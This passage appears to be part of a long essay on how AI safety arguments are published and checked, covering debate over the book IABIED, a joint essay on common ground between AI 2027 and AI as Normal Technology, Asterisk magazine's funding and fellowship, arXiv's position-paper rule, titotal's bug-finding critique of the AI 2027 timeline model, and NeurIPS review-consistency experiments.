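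Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered on LessWrong the same month in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He denied that the argument needs a fast takeoff. The AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until people have lost control, and he wrote that the authors chose this deliberately. He agreed that slow progress would give researchers useful practice, but said they would still have only one chance with the first system capable of taking over the world. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid, where experience with spacecraft helps but nobody gets a second try.

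Replying in the comments, Collier agreed that her review had been wrong to call an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. Her drafts had made finer distinctions, but she had published the most extreme wording. She still thought the book's argument depended on some radical break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. She said she objected chiefly to the authors' certainty, and would have accepted the claim that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

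In the version of the review now on Asterisk's website, Collier criticises the authors for not defending fast takeoff and notes that Yudkowsky denies relying on it. Other disputed claims remain. Harms had asked for a source for Collier's claim that, in the authors' view, a self-improving AI's supply of computing power would hardly matter, but the revised review repeats it without one. Collier mentions an earlier version once, in passing, but doesn't list her changes, so anyone quoting the review should keep a copy.

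This example weakens the case that editing prevents mistakes, because the magazine's own editor in chief published an overstatement that her drafts had avoided, and a forum user got her to withdraw it. Still, the review shows independence, which matters in a small field. Harms had hoped it would "help our cause". Collier wrote that she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than whether its arguments were sound, and she was willing to disappoint readers who shared her fears.

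*Lawfare*, a magazine about law and national security, reviewed the same book that December. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with a 2022 April Fools' Day post about MIRI's supposed new strategy, "death with dignity", which quickly introduces the institute to someone who has never heard of it. This review is probably a better starting point for a legislator's aide than Collier's. Collier writes as a member of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog, and much of her review concerns whether he has changed his mind since 2008, so someone who has already read him will get more from it.

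### Eleven points of agreement

In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. On November 12, Asterisk published a joint essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*.

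They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agree on these points:

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
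4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting make AI development safer.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
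11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find so few. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the authors together and wrote the first draft. They rewrote it until it represented their views, and Collier edited it. Asterisk contributed less to this argument than to the growth debate, but it offered a place to publish that belonged to neither side.

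Several of the points are easy to accept because they are weak claims, such as that AI *may* still fail to book a flight in 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* say they agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not arrive before then. Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

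A reader commenting on Asterisk's post asked what evidence from the next two or three years would change each side's mind. The essay doesn't list any, although its authors said they were working on ways to measure which future was coming. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* continues the deeper dispute elsewhere and rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without solving alignment.

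Agreement between opponents makes a claim more credible, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is right. All five authors also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. For mathematics, at least, that forecast failed within about a year. Clark reported in *Import AI* that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run.

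### Training people to write newsletters

Asterisk's editors also help people start blogs. In 2025 they ran a six-week fellowship for people who knew a lot about some aspect of AI but were not comfortable writing in public. The editors thought the conversations about AI in offices and co-working spaces were better than most of what appeared online, and they wanted more of that knowledge published.

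Asterisk's AI Blogging Fellowship offered 15 fellows a $1,000 stipend, a writing coach and help from the magazine's editors. Each fellow was to write three posts. The mentors included the bloggers Scott Alexander and Timothy Lee, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Dean Ball. More than 900 people applied, about 60 per place. Asterisk modelled the programme on the Roots of Progress fellowship, which had taken 24 people from well over 300 applicants the year before.

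Asterisk asked for $70,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. Of that, $40,000 would pay a contractor to develop and run the fellowship, and $30,000 would cover stipends. At the advertised rate of $1,000 each, 15 stipends would come to only $15,000. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered to fund the whole project, and Austin Chen of Manifund pledged $10,000.

The results of this funding are harder to judge. Asterisk planned to republish the fellows' work on a dedicated site, but Reletter's late-2025 directory entry, *Asterisk AI Fellows*, lists only four posts there, all announcements. The fellows were also writing on their own blogs, so the entry doesn't show how much they published. The more than 900 applications show that many people want an editor's help, even if they intend to publish without one afterwards.

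### Who reads Asterisk and who pays for it

Asterisk sells copies in bookshops and at newsstands across the United States, but its About page gives no figures for print or web readers. Reletter ranks Asterisk's Substack 184th among free science newsletters and charges for subscriber numbers. The joint essay had 161 likes on Substack, compared with seven for a panel discussion on AI and wealth, but neither the ranking nor the likes measure print readership.

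Subscriptions alone would not easily support the magazine. In 2023 a year's subscription cost $35, so it took 58 subscriptions to cover one author's $2,000 fee, before printing or salaries. The rest of the money comes from donors and a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. Asterisk doesn't give the size of the grant on its About page, so readers can't tell how well the magazine would manage without it.

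The worry is that Asterisk depends on Coefficient, which also pays many of the people the magazine writes about. Even if Coefficient never interferes, editors might go easy on organisations that share their funder, and Coefficient might prefer editors who already agree with it. In the 2023 AI issue, the editors wrote of AI's dangers that "we're scared too".

Asterisk answers that it has full editorial independence and discloses its relationship with funders in any story that may mention them. Some of what it prints supports this. It published Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why they expect much slower change than many AI safety researchers do. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy when he took the sceptical side in the growth debate. Collier's attack on MIRI is weaker evidence, since by her account most AI safety researchers disagree with MIRI. An essay arguing that Coefficient's AI grants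 had done harm would be stronger evidence.

The editors told donors on Manifund that they wanted more sources of money, especially for work on AI, because they did not want to be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective". They also didn't want the fellows to have to worry about such an association. Money from Nanda and Chen made the fellowship less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but both already supported AI safety work, so they added more variety to its sources of funding than to its funders' outlooks.

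Disclosure could go further too. The author's note under the online version of the growth debate names Clancy's employer but doesn't mention the employer's grant to the magazine. Print readers could find that grant listed beside the masthead. Asterisk's current promise to disclose funding covers stories that may mention a funder. But an essay could praise a research group that depends on Coefficient's grants without mentioning Coefficient, and readers would need the disclosure just as much.

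## The case for forums, arXiv and peer review, and how each venue catches errors

Many AI safety researchers post technical work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and never turn it into a paper. In 2022 a LessWrong user argued that some of them were wasting their effort. The user thought that most posts didn't belong on arXiv, but that a fair number were research articles in everything but format. If these were on arXiv, the user argued, machine learning academics could find them in a search and cite them without citing a forum. A consultant who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies supported the argument in the comments, saying that work not indexed by Google Scholar or the publication repositories almost never made it into a summary.

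The post's author thought submitting a suitable article might take less than an hour, but others found it harder. Neel Nanda printed one of his posts to a PDF and submitted it, and arXiv rejected it as a blog post. He then typeset it in LaTeX, the standard format for papers in the field, and arXiv rejected it again without giving a reason. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing a forum post about one approach to alignment, on top of earlier reading, then logged another 89 hours turning it into a paper. His co-author, David Manheim, added between 20 and 60 hours and put the total near 150, almost a month of full-time work. Some of that time went on margins and diagrams, but Manheim thought the new text, figures and citations had improved the work.

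Manheim had reason to think the effort could be worthwhile. A paper he wrote with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it, also began as a forum post. By 2022 the paper had 57 citations. The post alone would probably have had far fewer, because academics rarely cite forum posts.

### Whether a forum post is enough

In 2023, the machine learning academic David Krueger described on the Alignment Forum his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had told them to write up their work properly and submit it to conferences. They answered first that they already talked to everyone they needed to, and then that they were too busy. Krueger half-seriously concluded that funders should pay only people who produced work outsiders could assess. He also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from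 competition, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them.

Other users found that last point hard to believe, since anyone can read a forum post for free. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, objected that writing a conference paper takes time away from research. He thought that for some projects it would cut the amount of research done and shared with other specialists by half or more, especially if people started choosing problems that reviewers would like. Another user questioned Krueger's idea about funders, since thousands of people already had to produce such work to keep their funding and a dozen more might change little.

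Byrnes also doubted that papers reach more people. He wrote posts for neuroscientists in their own vocabulary and emailed them questions about their work. Some told him he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to have read their paper closely. He was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time getting papers through review.

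Manheim, who writes for both forums and journals, replied that Byrnes was unusually energetic about finding experts. Someone who only posts and waits won't get the same criticism, and can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would have "quickly demolished" the work as half-finished or as a repeat of work the writer hadn't read. Another commenter gave the example of LessWrong users discussing "semiotic physics", which he understood as the use of complex dynamics to study language models, as if no one had thought of it before.

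Manheim's experience supports his point, and also shows that arXiv is no substitute for review. He posted a paper there about "dynamic safety envelopes" without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already gone further. He later called it poorly researched and thought it should never have been posted. arXiv's moderators had let it through, but a reviewer who knew Christiano's work would probably have stopped it.

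Byrnes and Manheim disagreed less than it seems. Byrnes thought arXiv was sometimes a great choice because it makes a paper look citable for much less work than peer review, and Manheim advised people to start there for the same reason. ArXiv was therefore a reasonable compromise for researchers in 2023.

### arXiv stops taking most essays

That compromise largely disappeared on October 31, 2025, when arXiv's computer science section announced its peer-review requirement for position papers. *Attention Authors* applies the same rule to review articles, which survey existing research. An author who used to post an essay on arXiv, collect comments and then decide whether to submit it to a conference now has to get it through peer review before posting it there.

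arXiv's staff blamed the volume of submissions. They told readers that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write" and that hundreds of review articles were arriving every month, many of them little more than lists of references, as 404 Media reported. They also described the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy, since moderators had previously made exceptions for work of real interest. (404 Media's first version wrongly gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review. The outlet corrected the article and said so at the end.)

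The rule does not affect ordinary research articles like Nanda's. It affects conceptual work most. Rice and Manheim's paper set out the arguments for a research programme, and a moderator today could well call it a position paper. *Policies for specific content types* already listed opinion pieces among the submissions arXiv typically refuses.

Critics can post short comments on arXiv, but with rare exceptions only about papers that are also on arXiv. Each critic gets one comment per paper and must make any further points by revising that comment. Someone who wants to answer a company's safety report or a scenario on a website would normally have to write a complete research article.

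Conference tracks for position papers don't suit every essay either. In 2025 the organisers of the track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejected some submissions without review because they were too technical and narrow, and suggested the main track or a workshop instead. NeurIPS apologised for telling authors so little and, after "pretty intense" internal debate, sent a few of the papers to reviewers. An essay that mixes argument with a small experiment, as many AI safety posts do, could suit neither the position track nor the main track.

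Authors can also use servers other than arXiv. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, accepts essays and critiques, according to its *Moderation Policy*. Its moderators aim to post papers within three days and do not review them. When arXiv rejected a PDF of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, he put it on OSF, a general repository for research. Readers can cite it there, though fewer machine learning researchers will come across it by chance than on arXiv.

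### A physicist runs the model backwards

Supporters of forums can point to the public criticism of *AI 2027*, which is unusually well documented. The scenario came with a model of when a company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before it came out in April 2025, though some saw only parts of it. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

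On June 19 the computational physicist titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which goes through the model's equations and code. It appeared on titotal's Substack, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and was nearly as long as the documentation it criticised.

The simpler of the model's two methods relies on METR's "time horizon". An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to a curve on which the horizon starts at 15 minutes, doubles in 4.5 months, and then takes 10 percent less time over each further doubling. Added together, all the doublings that will ever happen take

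4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Suppose today's AI could manage only tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second. It would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, which would take 44 months, and within another month it could manage tasks of any length. As titotal conceded, a curve like this might be a fair approximation over a short period. But the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it, and had treated the 10 percent as certain even though the results depended heavily on it.

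The most useful discovery came from running the model backwards. The forecasters assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, and that this would rise to 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. A correct equation should also have given sensible figures for the past, but this one implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30 percent.

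Eli Lifland and his colleagues later traced this to a bug. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. They had meant to average only the speed-up beyond normal progress and then add 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. As a result, AI sped up research much too early in the published model. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

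The presentation also had problems. The second method appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model.

### How the authors answered

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors and agreed to some changes before it appeared. Less than five hours after it went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, he replied there on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted several mistakes and offered titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for corrections. He first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly change their overall forecast, then edited the comment to say that they might.

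A full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came about six months later, which is no faster than review at many conferences. By then the authors had also paid another critic, Peter Johnson, $500. Fixing all the problems the two critics had found, and a few smaller ones the authors had noticed, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

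They also dropped an argument about the shrinking gap between companies' internal and public models after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. They added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, replaced the graph, and explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with their medians somewhat later.

They kept their position on the main dispute, and now thought faster-than-exponential growth deserved more weight than they had given it. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. In response to titotal's advice against basing life decisions on such models, they said that people can't avoid guessing. Anyone deciding whether to start law school is relying on some view of how soon AI might do a lawyer's job, even if they never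 put a number on it.

That question is a matter of judgement, and no reviewer could have settled it. The bug, by contrast, could be found by calculation. Hundreds of early readers missed it, but a physicist with no special expertise in AI exposed it in their spare time by trying a calculation nobody else seems to have tried. The authors admitted that they would have found it themselves if they had tested the model against the past.

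Public criticism also led titotal to correct an error in the critique. In the first version, titotal accused the AI 2027 forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their documentation and called this a falsehood. The parameter was in a different section, and titotal apologised in a note that left the mistake visible. Mowshowitz praised the whole exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, singling out the shared code and the chance titotal gave the forecasters to respond.

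An ordinary post is unlikely to get this kind of scrutiny. The forecasters published their code, paid for corrections and answered politely. titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027*, critiqued it only because it kept spreading, and even then examined only the timelines section. A forum post with 300 readers may contain an equally bad bug that nobody ever looks for. Even in this case, readers missed a second bug. The critique pointed out that the doublings on the shared graph did not shrink by the advertised 15 percent, but the forecasters didn't discover until months later that this bug had produced the curve.

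### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review at least guarantees that somebody reads the paper. NeurIPS has twice measured how much the outcome depends on who reads it.

In 2014 the organisers had two committees independently review about a tenth of submissions, without knowing which papers were in the experiment. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. That is better than chance, since committees accepting papers at random at similar rates would have disagreed about more than a third. But they agreed mostly on rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

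NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received about five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the other committee had decided. Decisions were about as inconsistent as they had been seven years earlier, despite the growth in submissions.

The chairs of the 2014 conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. The reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but poor at identifying the best. So a researcher whose essay is turned down with mixed scores has good reason to submit it elsewhere, and one conference's rejection is little reason to think less of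 a preprint.

None of this measures how many errors reviewers catch. Two committees could agree to accept a paper and both miss a bug like the one in *AI 2027*, or disagree about whether a correct paper was interesting enough. Reviewers with several papers to read rarely have time to rerun an author's code. They may still improve a paper by asking for a missing comparison or pointing to earlier work. This is the benefit Manheim had in mind, and it doesn't show up in accept-or-reject decisions.

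The NeurIPS experiments and the *AI 2027* dispute don't show which venue is more accurate. The experiments covered hundreds of papers but measured agreement between reviewers, not how many errors they caught. The dispute involved real errors, but people remember it because the criticism worked, so it doesn't show how often such criticism fails. A fair test would be to plant the same mistakes in similar pieces, send some to reviewers, post others on a forum, and count how many mistakes each group found. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that reviewers and forum readers catch different errors. Reviewers will usually notice that an author has ignored a well-known literature, while a forum reader with spare time is more likely to run the code.

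arXiv's moderators look for something narrower still. Since 2026 they have watched for signs that nobody checked an AI's output, including, as CERN Courier reported, notes left by the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Finding one is good grounds for distrusting a paper. Its absence is no evidence that the numbers are right.

### Finding and citing the text later

Corrections make a text more accurate but harder to cite. Before publishing a critique of the *AI 2027* methodology, titotal saved a link to an archived copy because Lifland had said he would change it. Without that copy, later readers would find titotal criticising sentences that no longer existed. Anyone who criticises a forum post or newsletter should do the same. Critics of arXiv papers don't need to, because arXiv keeps the old versions up.

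arXiv has also made arrangements in case its own servers fail. In February 2026 it announced agreements with Portico, a nonprofit archive for scholarly work, and the German National Library of Science and Technology to preserve its papers, according to Library Technology Guides (2026). A newsletter usually has no such backup unless the author makes one.

Essays that arXiv no longer accepts can still get a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a document even if its web address changes. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's new rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their position papers there and receive a DOI. OSF and similar repositories offer much the same service to authors outside Stanford. An author can post an essay on a forum for comments, then deposit the corrected version for people who want to cite it.

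Other writers divide their work by quality. Jeff Kaufman, a prolific blogger, used to send every post to LessWrong, Facebook and Substack. Readers told him they liked his writing but found too few of the posts interesting. In *Substack for Best Posts* (2025), he announced that Substack subscribers would get only the best 10 to 25 percent, about two to four posts a month, while everything would still go to LessWrong.

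Kaufman writes a typical post in a single pass of about 45 minutes. He finds any review before publication painful, and he thinks he would write less of everything if he had to keep weaker posts to himself. Publishing everything somewhere keeps him in practice, and choosing afterwards which posts to email means people get fewer emails. If he waits a day or two before emailing a post, he can also see how LessWrong readers respond to it first.

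A LessWrong commenter liked the plan but pointed out the usual drawback of cross-posting, that it splits the discussion. Kaufman invited comments on the announcement in five places. Such a split would matter more for a disputed argument about AI than for a post about penny whistles.
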